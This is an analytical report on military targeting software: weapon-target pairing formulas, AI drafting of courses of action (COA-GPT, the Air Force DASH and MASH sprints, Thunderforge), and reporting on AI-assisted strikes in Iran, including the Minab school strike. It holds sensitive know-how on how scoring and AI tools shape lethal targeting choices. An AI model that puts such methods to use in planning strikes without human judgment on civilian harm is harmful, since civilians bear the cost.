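The joint force commander wants the air-defence radar 150 metres from houses blinded for two hours while transport aircraft pass. The numbers in this example are invented. The bomb gains 7, as before. If the designers subtract 2 for the cost of the munition, the strike still wins with a score of 5. If they also subtract 6 for expected harm to civilians, the strike scores −1, and withholding wins with 0. That 0 is only a baseline, and the transports would still have to fly past a working radar.

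Jamming gains nothing if only destruction counts, because noise doesn't break an antenna. Subtracting 1 for the aircraft's time gives it a score of −1, which is worse than doing nothing. But the designers can keep the formula and redefine $p_{ij}$ as the probability that the radar passes no usable tracks during the two hours. If jamming has a 0.8 chance of achieving this, it gains 8, or 7 after subtracting 1 for the aircraft's time. The bomb's probability stays at 0.7, since a wrecked antenna passes no tracks either.

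| Option | Destruction only | Destruction, minus cost and harm | Function denied | Function denied, minus cost and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One bomb | 7 | −1 | 7 | −1 |
| Jamming | 0 | −1 | 8 | 7 |
| Bomb and jamming together | 7 | −2 | 9.4 | 0.4 |

Bombing wins in the first column of scores, although adding the jammer would do no harm there. Taking no action wins in the second, bombing and jamming together win in the third, and jamming alone wins in the fourth. The radar and the aircraft are the same in all four columns. An option can win only if it is on the list, the score counts its effect, and someone has supplied a figure for how well it works.

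The third column of scores shows why adding a jammer to the list may not prevent a bombing. The designers have chosen the right effect, but the score has no penalty for using the bomb, so the best total comes from sending both: 10 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.2) = 9.4. Jamming replaces the bomb only when the score includes a reason to avoid bombing. The Joint Staff's trainers found a similar pattern in their examples from real headquarters, where non-kinetic action usually accompanied strikes.

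Somebody has to choose these numbers, and small changes can reverse the result. If an officer raises the radar's value from 10 to 12, the bomb's score goes from −1 to 0.4 and a strike beats no action, although nothing has changed on the ground. The result also depends on the period covered. If the transports had to cross on ten nights, ten jamming flights would cost 10 and jamming would score −2, below the bomb's −1. For a radar in open desert, with no harm to subtract, the bomb would score 5 and be the clear choice for a long campaign.

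Designers can set a ceiling on expected civilian harm instead of combining harm and target value in a single score. The software would then exclude any pairing that exceeded the ceiling, however high a value was assigned to the radar. The commander would still have to judge whether a strike below the ceiling was proportionate.

Adding up scores target by target can also misrepresent the mission. Suppose a second radar covers the same route. The basic formula credits 7 points for bombing only one radar, although the transports are no safer. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) gives a version that instead maximizes the chance of hitting every target, so bombing only one radar scores nothing. One bomb on each succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and if the designers count jamming as a hit, jamming both succeeds with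 probability 0.64.

Some alternatives don't fit any of these versions, because $x_{ij}$, like an asset-target interaction, always pairs an asset with a target. The software could report that taking no action scores best, but a planner would still have to think of flying around the town instead.

### Which published methods allow no action?

Researchers call the choice to assign nothing a null assignment. Whether a method allows it can depend on a single symbol in the method's conditions. A weapon can stay unused if the conditions allow it at most one target (≤ 1), but not if they require exactly one (= 1).

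*Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), which uses a large language model to help assign interceptors, requires every interceptor to go to exactly one target. That makes sense in defence, where an unused interceptor may be a wasted chance to stop an attack. If the same rule applied to the radar, the staff would have to drop the bomb.

Norkin includes a special case in which every target receives exactly one weapon, so no target can be left alone. The paper also includes a condition that sets a minimum probability of hitting each target. If the staff required 0.9 for the radar, one bomb with a 0.7 chance of hitting would not be enough, but two would have a combined chance of 0.91. The software would have to recommend two bombs regardless of how many people lived nearby, unless another asset could also meet the requirement.

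Other versions allow restraint, mostly to save weapons. Norkin subtracts the cost of the weapons from the damage they are expected to do. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026), a method for networks of autonomous platforms, similarly adds weapon costs to the surviving value of the targets and assigns each weapon to at most one target. Under either rule, a weapon stays unused when it costs more than the value it would remove. A bomb would have to cost more than 7 to be withheld from the radar. Neither rule includes a separate penalty for harm to bystanders, though a designer could add one in the same way.

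A designer can also keep the measures separate. *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025) treats the survival of targets and the consumption of weapons as two objectives. A method of this type can give the staff a range of plans, from those that use few weapons to those that use many, and let a person choose among them. Nobody then has to decide in advance how heavily to weigh the use of a bomb against the survival of a target. If harm to civilians were one of the objectives, a commander could see how much a plan more dangerous to civilians would raise the chance of destroying the targets.

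One published method does count harm to bystanders. In *Effect-based weapon-target assignment with minimised collateral damage*, Bogdanowicz, Tolano and Patel (2016) start from the effect the staff wants on each target and look for the assignment that achieves it with the least overkill and collateral damage. This is close to doctrine's aim of using only as much force as the desired effect requires. But they express effects as kill probabilities or percentages of damage. The method can therefore find the least harmful strike that meets the requirement, but it gives no basis for preferring a jammer that damages nothing.

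A weapon-pairing algorithm can represent delay only if the problem has more than one stage. In the version Ahuja and colleagues call dynamic, the force uses some weapons, assesses the outcome and then decides what to do next. Suppose the aircraft drops one bomb on the radar and keeps the other until somebody has checked the damage. The overall chance of success is still 0.91, but the force uses 1.3 bombs on average instead of two, because it needs the second only three times in ten.

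A staged method could also show that waiting is worthwhile. If the street beside the radar empties after midnight and expected harm falls from 6 to 2, the bomb's score rises from −1 to 3. A single-stage method would compare only a strike now with no strike. Jamming would still score higher than either strike, at 7.

These methods assign weapons or interceptors and mostly measure success as destruction, damage or interception. The mathematics doesn't require this, so anyone who can supply a cost and a probability for a jammer can include it in the formula.

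### Why nonlethal means are hard to enter

That probability is often missing. If the database has no figure for jamming a particular radar, a programmer may treat the blank as zero or leave the option out. Either way, jamming disappears from the recommendations, and the operator can't tell whether it would fail or nobody has entered the data.

Staffs had this problem before the current software. Salas (2017), then a serving major, wrote in *Integrating Lethal and Nonlethal Effects* that the targeting databases of the time had no place for many of the attributes that nonkinetic planning needs. Some databases ran separately, at different levels of classification. As a result, targeting boards had target folders that did not contain every option.

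A rough estimate would sometimes be enough. In the radar example, jamming beats both the bomb and no action if its chance of working is above 0.1. If specialists can say only that the chance is between 0.4 and 0.9, jamming scores between 3 and 8 after its cost is subtracted, so it beats both alternatives across the whole range. Software that accepted a range could therefore rank jamming first without a precise figure. For the radar in the desert, where the bomb scores 5, the chance would have to exceed 0.6. The same range falls on both sides of that threshold, so the staff would have to ask a specialist.

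Ranking options by time to strike, distance and fuel, as in the MSS demonstration, also works poorly for nonlethal options. A jamming aircraft has a position, but its usefulness depends mainly on whether its signal can reach the radar's receiver with enough power. Distance and fuel matter little for a cyber unit, and the time it needs to produce an effect may depend on whether somebody gained access to the network months earlier. A conversation with a militia leader also can't be sensibly ranked by distance.

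The authority to act often sits above the headquarters using the software. Suppose a cyber operation has a 0.9 chance of blinding the radar once approved, and a 0.5 chance of being approved in time. Its overall chance of success is 0.45, so its expected gain is 4.5 before any costs. That is better than doing nothing, so the request is worth making. But the operation never appears if the programmer has limited the list to assets already authorized. That limit is reasonable when a missile launcher is about to move, but for a target planned for next week it removes an option that the staff still has time to obtain.

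Lack of access to data is another problem. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider it a bigger obstacle than writing the software, because individual units hold much of the information in slides and spreadsheets they designed themselves. They were writing about ammunition supply and air tasking. The problem is probably worse for cyber capabilities, whose owners have stronger reasons not to share the details.

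Estimates of many nonlethal effects improve slowly because the effects take a long time to assess. According to *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*, a fiscal 2025 report from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), the group collects mission reports, weaponeering data and video from strikes. It uses them partly to check its prediction tools, so the figures for bombs can improve with every campaign. The report describes no comparable collection for jamming or cyber operations.

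### What official tools cover

US forces have begun to fill the data gap, faster for some means than for others. Salas suggested in 2017 that the services develop a nonkinetic or cyberspace counterpart to the manuals used to predict the effects of munitions. By the end of fiscal 2025, the group that produces those manuals had several such tools, which DOT&E describes.

| Means | Prediction tool | Status in fiscal 2025 |
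|---|---|---|
| Bombs and missiles | JMEM Weaponeering System | In daily use; predicts the probability of a kill |
| Cyber operations | Cyber Operations Lethality and Effectiveness (COLE) | Version 4.1 deployed |
| Lasers | Joint Laser Weaponeering Software | Version 2 fielded |
| High-power microwaves | JHAWKS | Test version, limited to one drone and one stationary source |
| Jamming | Joint Electronic Attack Prediction (JEAP) | In development; specialists help units on request |
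| Influence operations | None described | Named only in a heading |

COLE is the clearest official evidence of a fielded US tool that proposes nonlethal means. Planners use it to model an enemy network and look for weaknesses. Its "attack-path optimizer" automatically generates possible courses of action. As in the demonstrations of MSS, "course of action" seems to have a narrower meaning than in joint planning. Here it seems to mean a route through a network.

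JEAP would matter more for the radar, because one of its purposes is to predict what US electronic attack does to enemy emitters. Until the finished tool reaches units, planners can get a figure for a bomb from a program but have to ask for help to get one for jamming. In a busy week, that difference could determine what gets onto a list.

Each tool also works mainly within its own field. A weaponeer can compare one bomb with another, and a cyber planner can compare two routes into a network, but neither comparison shows whether the force should bomb the radar or interfere with its network. DOT&E describes work that may help, including software that will let users link desired effects to tasks in an operational plan. A staff could then record "no usable tracks for two hours" as the aim and judge every means against it. DOT&E does not say whether COLE or JEAP supplies data to MSS, and CSIS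 leaves open whether the MSS ranking can include a jammer or a cyber unit.

The vocabulary could cause trouble when someone does combine the tools. DOT&E describes the nonkinetic tools, including those for cyber and the electromagnetic spectrum, as estimating "lethal effects". This wording may only be a habit from the office's long experience with munitions. But if a designer took it literally and gave every means a single lethality score, the jammer would again be scored as it was in the first column of the radar table.

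The testing that could make these figures more reliable is also behind. DOT&E found that the limited tests of the Pentagon's joint cyber systems in fiscal 2025 were not enough to judge how effective the systems are in operations. It also lists cyber and the electromagnetic spectrum among the areas where its capacity to test has gaps. Software can turn a weakly tested estimate into a score with two decimal places that looks the same on screen as a score from a well-tested estimate.

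### Could software list more options than a hurried staff?

There is a good case that software would do better than people here, even with imperfect data. Salas describes a staff that plans to bomb an enemy command post, then discovers that the blast would endanger its surroundings. Only then do the planners look for another way to cut the enemy's communications, such as a network attack, and the delay threatens the operation. At the air operations centres Salas describes, most nonkinetic experts worked in divisions that came late in the process, so they matched jammers and cyber units to plans others had already written.

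Software with nonlethal means on its list could suggest them for every target from the beginning, even without a specialist in the room. The people in the room may have little experience with such means, and an officer who has never seen a jammer work is unlikely to suggest one with ten minutes left. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cyber, Electronic Warfare Key to Winning Future Fights, DARPA Official Says*, Rob McHenry, deputy director of the Pentagon research agency DARPA, observed in June 2025 that most training exercises for pilots keep nonkinetic effects separate from tactics.

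DASH-2, an Air Force experiment in Las Vegas in summer 2025, shows how quickly software can produce a list of options. Six company teams and one Air Force team built tools to match aircraft and weapons to targets, and crews using the tools competed against crews without them. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, a general who represented the Space Force on the team behind the experiment says the software produced ten options in roughly eight seconds, while the human crews took 16 minutes to produce three. The Air Force's own account, Henley (2025), *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, gives a similar time but puts the number of options at 30 times the human figure, which doesn't match the general's count.

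Some of the software's options were not viable. In the general's example, it might recommend a weapon with an infrared sensor on a cloudy day because it had not accounted for the weather. A crew would have to check for such mistakes, but at a minute per option, checking all ten would still take less time than the human crews needed to come up with three.

The experiment is weaker evidence that software widens the choice of means. According to The War Zone, the tools were meant to help operators select a weapon to "destroy" a target, and neither account mentions a nonlethal option. A commander who needed to spare the houses near the radar could find ten pairings of aircraft and bomb all useless, even though ten may look more thorough than three. The same software might have ranked a jammer near the top if the organizers had asked for ways to disable the target for two hours and had provided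 the necessary data.

Software could also detect when an option has become worse. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, from the US research organization CNA, proposes using object recognition to warn a force when more people appear near a target, and AI to detect changes since the staff made its collateral damage estimate. Suppose the estimate for the radar put expected harm at 4, which gave the bomb a score of 1, narrowly better than no action. A family then returns to one of the houses, the software raises the figure to 6, and the bomb's score falls to −1. If the ranking counts only time, distance and fuel, the bomb keeps its place on the list, and an operator has to notice the warning and stop the strike.

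## Does software that drafts courses of action give commanders real alternatives?

Software can draft courses of action (COAs) far faster than a staff can, and in one US Air Force experiment the best program also produced a larger share of workable ones. It is less clear whether those drafts were real alternatives, because the published results of the main US experiments do not record how many of the software's options were nonlethal or how many different ideas they represented.

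### How a drafting program works

Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, describe an early example from the Army Research Laboratory. It relies on a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and works in four stages:

1. *Inputs.* The user supplies the mission, a description of the terrain and a list of all friendly and enemy units with their positions. One version also accepts a map as an image. A standing prompt adds short extracts from military doctrine on forms of manoeuvre, such as the envelopment, and on offensive and defensive tasks.
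2. *Generation.* Within seconds, the model writes a COA with a name, a short description of the strategy and one command for each friendly unit.
3. *Human revision.* The user sees the plan drawn on a map and types changes in ordinary language, and the model rewrites the plan.
4. *Simulation.* Once the user approves the plan, a game engine plays it out several times and records a score and the losses on each side.

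Other programs search for good plans by trial and error, which takes much more preparation. One that Goecks and Waytowich used for comparison had trained on 112,000 simulated battles and could not adapt immediately to a new map.

Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy the enemy and take an objective. The game's built-in program controlled 17 enemy units, which held fixed positions or flew a fixed patrol. The researchers generated five courses of action with each version of COA-GPT and ran each one ten times. A human expert played the same scenario 15 times.

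With text inputs and no human revision, COA-GPT outscored the earlier programs on average. After human corrections, its best version came within 3.4 per cent of the expert's mean score. It also lost more friendly units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because it gave each unit a single order at the start, while the expert could steer units throughout the battle.

The test did not allow for a nonlethal option. The program could give only two commands, and both were attacks. One sent a unit to a location and had it fight anything it met on the way, and the other sent it to attack a particular enemy unit. The mission was to "destroy all hostile forces". The score added points for each enemy unit eliminated and each friendly unit that crossed a bridge, and deducted points for retreating. Even if the language model's training data covered jamming extensively, the program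 had no command for it.

Under the standing prompt's version of doctrine's "distinguishable" test, each COA "must differ significantly from the others", and the model was to explain how its plan did so. But the researchers sent the mission with a request for "a single military course of action", so the answer contained no other COA for comparison.

COA-GPT has since become a larger Army testbed. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), soldiers tried it at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026 as part of the Army's largest experiment. Leaders can now show what they want by drawing on a shared map, and researchers can swap components without rebuilding the system. The programme manager said the system lets soldiers "generate and compare" options, but the announcement gives no results.

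### The Air Force experiments

The best numbers come from an Air Force series of events, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the first, in April 2025, software developers and military operators spent two weeks building prototypes together, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports the Air Force's claim that AI made planning seven times faster in that sprint without adding mistakes.

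The Department of War reported that in DASH-2, the weapon-matching experiment of summer 2025, two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. It judged the software to be as accurate as people. In one case 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent.

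An officer who spent a minute on each option would need five hours to check 300. If 70 per cent were valid, the other 90 would be wrong, and the mistakes might be hard to spot. Breaking Defense notes that the errors in DASH-2 were subtle, so correcting them takes more expertise.

DASH-3, held in September 2025, offers the most detailed comparison of the validity of human and software COAs. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems that combined air, sea, space and cyber operations. People took about 19 minutes to generate COAs, and Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 48 per cent of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options met the same standard.

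That 97 per cent comes from one tool, and the Air Force did not give rates for the others. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the team behind the series, said the tool's developers had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance beforehand. The organizers deliberately gave the human participants unfamiliar problems, an hour to solve them and about 20 pages to read in advance. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

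The Air Force itself judged which plans were valid. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense gives the criteria or reports whether the judges knew which plans came from software.

DASH-3 went beyond strikes. Participants had to find new bases for aircraft whose home airfield was damaged, investigate a strange electromagnetic signal and protect a drifting Navy ship. The briefing data gave probabilities of defeating a given target for jammers as well as missiles, so the tools had the kind of figure that pairing software often lacks for nonlethal means. But those missions never called for a strike, and the published accounts do not show how often people or software offered a non-strike option when the staff expected to bomb something.

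### Building a plan around a match

In May 2026 the Air Force linked several programs in a larger experiment, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH). *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes three functions that run in order. The first recommends actions the force could take against a target. The second takes a list of possible effects and ranks the capabilities that could produce each one. The third turns each ranked match into a "battle COA" by adding the supporting capabilities it needs.

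In the earlier radar example, the first function largely determines the range of choice. If its list includes "blind the radar for two hours", the second function can rank a jamming aircraft highly and the third can build a plan around it. If the list contains only "destroy the radar", the jamming aircraft can appear in a plan only as support for a bombing strike. Flying around the town has no obvious place in the sequence, because every plan starts from an action against the target.

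In joint planning, a staff first drafts COAs from the mission and then works out which targets matter to the one the commander chooses. A MASH plan may cover more aircraft and more hours than a weapon pairing, but it is still closer to an engagement option than to a COA in the JP 5-0 sense.

The operators who used the MASH tools also evaluated them. One captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, and could now finish five or six in that time. The volume and quality of the COAs also rose in the second week, after developers had changed the tools in response to feedback. The crews had another week of practice by then, which may explain some of the improvement.

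Ohlund said the experiment showed that such tools could expand "the volume of viable options", according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, although the data analysis was still under way. The earlier sprints also measured volume. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that a further DASH, in July 2026, compared runs with and without the companies' software and changed the rules of engagement during the scenario. Changing the rules would be a good way to test whether a tool switches to nonlethal means when a strike is forbidden. Henley gives no option counts or validity rates for the July runs.

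### Thunderforge and plans for whole missions

Thunderforge is closer to the planning that JP 5-0 describes. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, chose Scale AI to lead the project, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners, according to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025). The first users were to be the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the system would draft operation plans and orders, wargame COAs automatically, and compare their advantages, disadvantages and risks.

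The Indo-Pacific command planned to use Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which its headquarters and component staffs face a simulated enemy. An official there told Defense One that the software would help with simulation and with assessing courses of action (*INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*).

The figure most often cited for the project is a 36 per cent increase in speed. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a Breaking Defense item about a Scale AI e-book, a "leading defense research organization" found that planning teams completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster than control groups, with output at least as good. The summary does not name the organization or give the size of the groups. *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, Scale AI's advertisement for the e-book, applies the figure to planning in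 general.

Mission analysis comes just before staffs draft courses of action (COAs), so a staff that finishes it early has more time to draft alternatives. But the 36 per cent figure does not show that the staff used the time that way or that its COAs differed more from each other.

According to the same summary, AI agents can build a scenario for a computer simulation in hours, a job that used to take weeks of specialist coding. This claim bears more directly on alternatives, because a staff that can build simulations that quickly has time to test a third COA, or a second one that it takes seriously.

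### When thirty options are one course of action

Ohlund explained the value of machine drafting to Henley with the example of a bomber that can attack from several directions. Each approach carries its own risks and needs different support, such as cyber operations, refuelling or the suppression of air defences. Under JP 5-0, a different approach might count as a different scheme of manoeuvre, so two of these plans could pass the "distinguishable" test. But in every plan the same bomber attacks the same target, and the cyber unit only supports it.

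Software can list many options that all amount to one COA. Suppose a staff asks for ways to supply the cut-off garrison from the earlier example, and the software combines five types of aircraft with six munitions and returns 30 options. In each, one aircraft bombs the radar and the transports then take the direct route. The options don't differ in any of the six respects that JP 5-0 lists, so they are only different ways of carrying out the same strike within a single COA.

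An evaluator could measure this by recording how each plan stands in those six respects. For three ways of supplying the garrison, the record might look like this:

| Respect | Bomb the radar | Jam the radar | Use the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effort | Transport aircraft | Transport aircraft | Truck convoy |
| Scheme of manoeuvre | Direct air route | Air route around the town | Road |
| Timing | In sequence: strike, then flight | At the same time: jamming during the flight | At the same time: escort moves with the convoy |
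| Primary mechanism | Destroy the radar | Blind the radar | Avoid the need to fly |
| Organization of the force | Air units | Air units | Ground units |
| Reserves | None | None | None |

Bombing and jamming differ in three respects, bombing and the road in five, and jamming and the road in four. Two plans that differ only in which bomb they use count as differing in none of these respects. Averaging the differences over every pair of plans on a list gives one measure of the list's diversity.

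A second measure asks how evenly the list is spread over the different COAs:

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2}$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the list that belongs to course of action (COA) $k$, and $N$ is the effective number of COAs. $N$ is 1 if all the plans belong to one COA, and 3 if three COAs have equal shares. Ecologists use the same formula to measure species diversity.

| List | Plans | Different COAs | Effective number of COAs | Average differences per pair |
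|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bombing | 30 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 28 bombing, one jamming, one road | 30 | 3 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| One of each | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

The mixed list of 30 contains the same three COAs as the list of three, so a commander who reads it to the end has the same choice, but few commanders will read that far. If the plans appear in random order, the first five have a 69 per cent chance of all being bombing plans. If the software ranks them by time to strike, the road plan may come last every time.

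Simulation scores are a weaker guide to how much plans differ. Because the StarCraft game is mostly deterministic, Goecks and Waytowich attributed the spread in COA-GPT's scores, which narrowed after human corrections, to diversity among its plans. But two frontal attacks can score differently if one crosses at a badly defended bridge, and a bombing plan and a jamming plan can score the same if both get the supplies through.

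Software could also compare the wording of the plans. This would take little work, but it would count one plan described in two ways as two plans. Coding by hand avoids that problem but requires judgment calls, such as whether a 20-kilometre detour is a new scheme of manoeuvre. Two officers could code the plans separately, without knowing whether a person or a program wrote them, and researchers could report how often the officers disagreed.

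A measure of diversity should count only valid plans, because otherwise a program could raise its score by adding absurd ones. A validity rate alone isn't enough either, since it does not fall when a program repeats itself. At the rates reported from DASH-3, 30 drafts from the best tool would include about 29 valid plans, but these could all be versions of one COA. Three drafts from a human crew would include one or two valid plans. If the crew had two, one to bomb the radar and one to jam it, it would have given the commander more choice than 29 versions of one COA, despite being slower.

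### The case for cheap drafting

Staffs add "throwaway" COAs partly because a serious alternative takes hours they would rather spend on their favourite. Drafting software saves most of that time. A commander could ask for a plan that leaves the radar standing and receive a first version before the briefing ends. Lack of time would then no longer explain a weak second COA.

Staffs could use the saved hours for wargaming. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software that plans ammunition deliveries to save time too, which staffs could use to explore more alternatives than they can now, or simply to react faster.

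Software can help with the wargame too. A photograph in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) shows students at a November 2025 exercise at the college meeting to check enemy reactions that an AI tool had generated. A program can also test every COA against the same enemy responses, as JP 5-0 requires. But if one model drafts both the plan and the enemy's response, both may leave out the same things.

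The experiments support drafting software most strongly where staffs lack knowledge. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the new information in DASH-3 often overwhelmed people, who forgot or misremembered it under pressure, while the best tools retained all of it. A tool that retains the jammer's data could make up for an airman's inexperience with electronic warfare.

Software might also present options that need higher approval. In Henley's account of MASH, Ohlund said that an air battle manager has no authority to carry out a space or cyber operation but should still prepare such options for a general who does. He wants computers to consider "every possible multi-domain effect" and give the right commander a better "menu of decisions". A tool built that way would list the cyber operation against the radar along with the approval it needs.

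An article from Harvard's Belfer Center adds that AI agents could reduce groupthink and "favor-chasing", which could open new approaches for decision-makers. Software has no career to advance by agreeing with a commander, but it does work from the commander's instructions. A commander who types "destroy the radar" will probably get many plans, all for destroying it.

### What a staff may lose

Thirty drafts from one model are not independent, because each starts from the same prompt, data and list of permitted actions. Another request may change the munition but keep the same idea. The 2024 version of COA-GPT is an extreme case, because both of its commands were attacks. A commander could ask several companies' models for drafts, and the Air Force has shown in MASH that it can connect different companies' programs in one system. Using several models would help less if an earlier program in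 the system gave them all the same list of effects.

Developers can also build a staff's habits into the software. In DASH-2, according to The War Zone, they watched crews work without AI and designed their tools around the needs and processes they saw. This is a sensible way to make tools that crews will use, but if those crews treated jamming only as support for a strike, the tools would probably take seconds to draft courses of action that use it only that way.

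Human revision of the software's drafts may not widen the range of options. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, told Henley that some of the drafts were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. A staff that spends its time on the remaining 20 per cent is refining a single option, much as Gary Klein recommends. But Klein's argument depends on the planner's experience, whereas here the first idea comes from a program and the officer improving it may be a novice.

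The other objection is that officers come to understand a plan by drafting it. An officer who has worked out the jamming plan knows why the jammer must be on station before the transports turn, how much fuel it can spare and what happens if it arrives late. If the jammer breaks down, that officer already knows which parts of the plan depend on it, while a staff that only approved a finished draft has to work this out as the transports wait.

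Supporters of drafting software can answer that staffs also learn a plan by wargaming it, and may learn more if they have longer to do it. This reply is fair when the staff holds the wargame, but less convincing in a crisis, when the software's speed may lead a commander to expect an order within the hour.

The experiments do not settle this dispute, because their published results cover speed, volume and validity, but not how well officers remembered a plan that software had written or how well they changed it when something went wrong. Elizabeth Frost, who led the July 2026 sprint for the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Henley that well-designed software can free an operator's "cognitive resources". Operators might use that capacity to understand the plan or to take on more tasks. The U.S. Army intends to study how drafting software changes the work of planning staffs and which mental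 skills planners will need most, but soldiers are already trying out the tool.

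## What does the record of AI-assisted strikes show about these steps?

The public record of AI-assisted strikes contains much more about speed and casualties than about staff work. The relevant questions for each case are whether the staff analysed nonlethal means, whether anyone presented the commander with alternatives, and whether anyone recorded either step. Most of the planning files are secret, so a missing answer usually means that nobody outside has seen the file, not that the staff skipped the step.

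### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS reports that in the first 24 hours US forces used the Maven Smart System (MSS) to help strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times as many as was possible before the system. CSIS does not give the earlier figure. By 8 April, US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to White House numbers that Klare reports. These included over 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. That is an average of about 342 a day, roughly a third of the first day's rate.

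A thousand targets in 24 hours is about 42 an hour, or one every 86 seconds on average. That is the interval between targets struck, and it doesn't show how long an officer had to consider each one, which also depends on how many people were approving targets. If each approval took half an hour, 1,000 targets would need 500 hours of work, which 21 teams working around the clock could do in a day. If each took 30 seconds, a single team could approve them all in under nine hours. The number of people who approved targets is not public.

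Staffs had also done much of the work earlier. US officials had been developing possible targets in Iran for several years and added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, according to an Independent report carried in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. A staff can choose the weapon and estimate collateral damage for a fixed building months ahead, leaving only a last check that the target is still valid.

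There is better evidence that staffs were in a hurry. Bloomberg's September 2026 investigation drew on officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. According to the summary in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), building and vetting target lists had once taken hours but took minutes with MSS. Unlike the 86 seconds, these figures describe the time people spent on the task. They don't show how much of the time was saved by copying data faster and how much by checking less.

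Accounts also differ on what the AI contributed to the choice of targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's Claude model, working inside MSS, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with MSS and other software to identify points of interest. Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* cites a source close to Anthropic who said Claude did not draw up target lists. Part of the disagreement may be over the word "target", since a point of interest becomes a target only when someone nominates it.

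The broadest claims about AI-assisted strikes have the weakest support. Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. The Reuters report he links to dates from 20 March, well before the White House count reached 13,000, so it is unlikely to have covered them all. "Supported" could also mean anything from nominating a target to showing it on a map. Another broad claim comes from one side in the war. In November, Iran's envoy to the United Nations alleged that the US military had used AI from Palantir and Anthropic to select some 2,000 targets in four days, according to NewsAgo's *Iran denounces U.S. use of AI in war* (2026).

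None of these numbers measures how often staffs chose jamming, a cyber operation or no action. The White House tally counts targets struck, so it would omit a radar that US forces jammed but did not strike. Klare and CSIS do not discuss nonlethal action in the campaign, but they were writing about AI-assisted strikes, so their accounts don't show what else the force did. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and "simulating battle scenarios". The simulations come closest to comparing courses of action, though staffs could equally have used them to rehearse a single plan.

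### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg reported that at least 123 children were killed, a UN fact-finding mission counted at least 156 dead in all, and Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. Air Force Times reports that satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show a wall between the two by 2016. The school also had its own website.

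NPR reported in March that a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame, and in early July the Associated Press found that the administration had still not directly accepted responsibility (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, 2026).

In September the UN mission concluded that a US Tomahawk missile had been aimed at the school and that the strike was a war crime, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). The war crime finding is a legal judgment by investigators, not a court's verdict. The missile seems to have hit the building it was aimed at, which fits a Washington Post report, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that traced the mistake to a probable intelligence error on the target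 list.

#### Which step failed?

According to the available reporting, the error began in target development, phase 2 of the joint targeting cycle. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The Decoder, summarizing a Los Angeles Times report, says the tool was not linked to the official target database, which still listed the building as a naval facility. Analysts reviewed the site several times, but nobody updated the entry.

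The database was the Modernized Integrated Database, which dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual input. Its replacement is years late. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees both, had also given Iran's navy less attention than Iran's missiles, China or North Korea, according to The New York Times.

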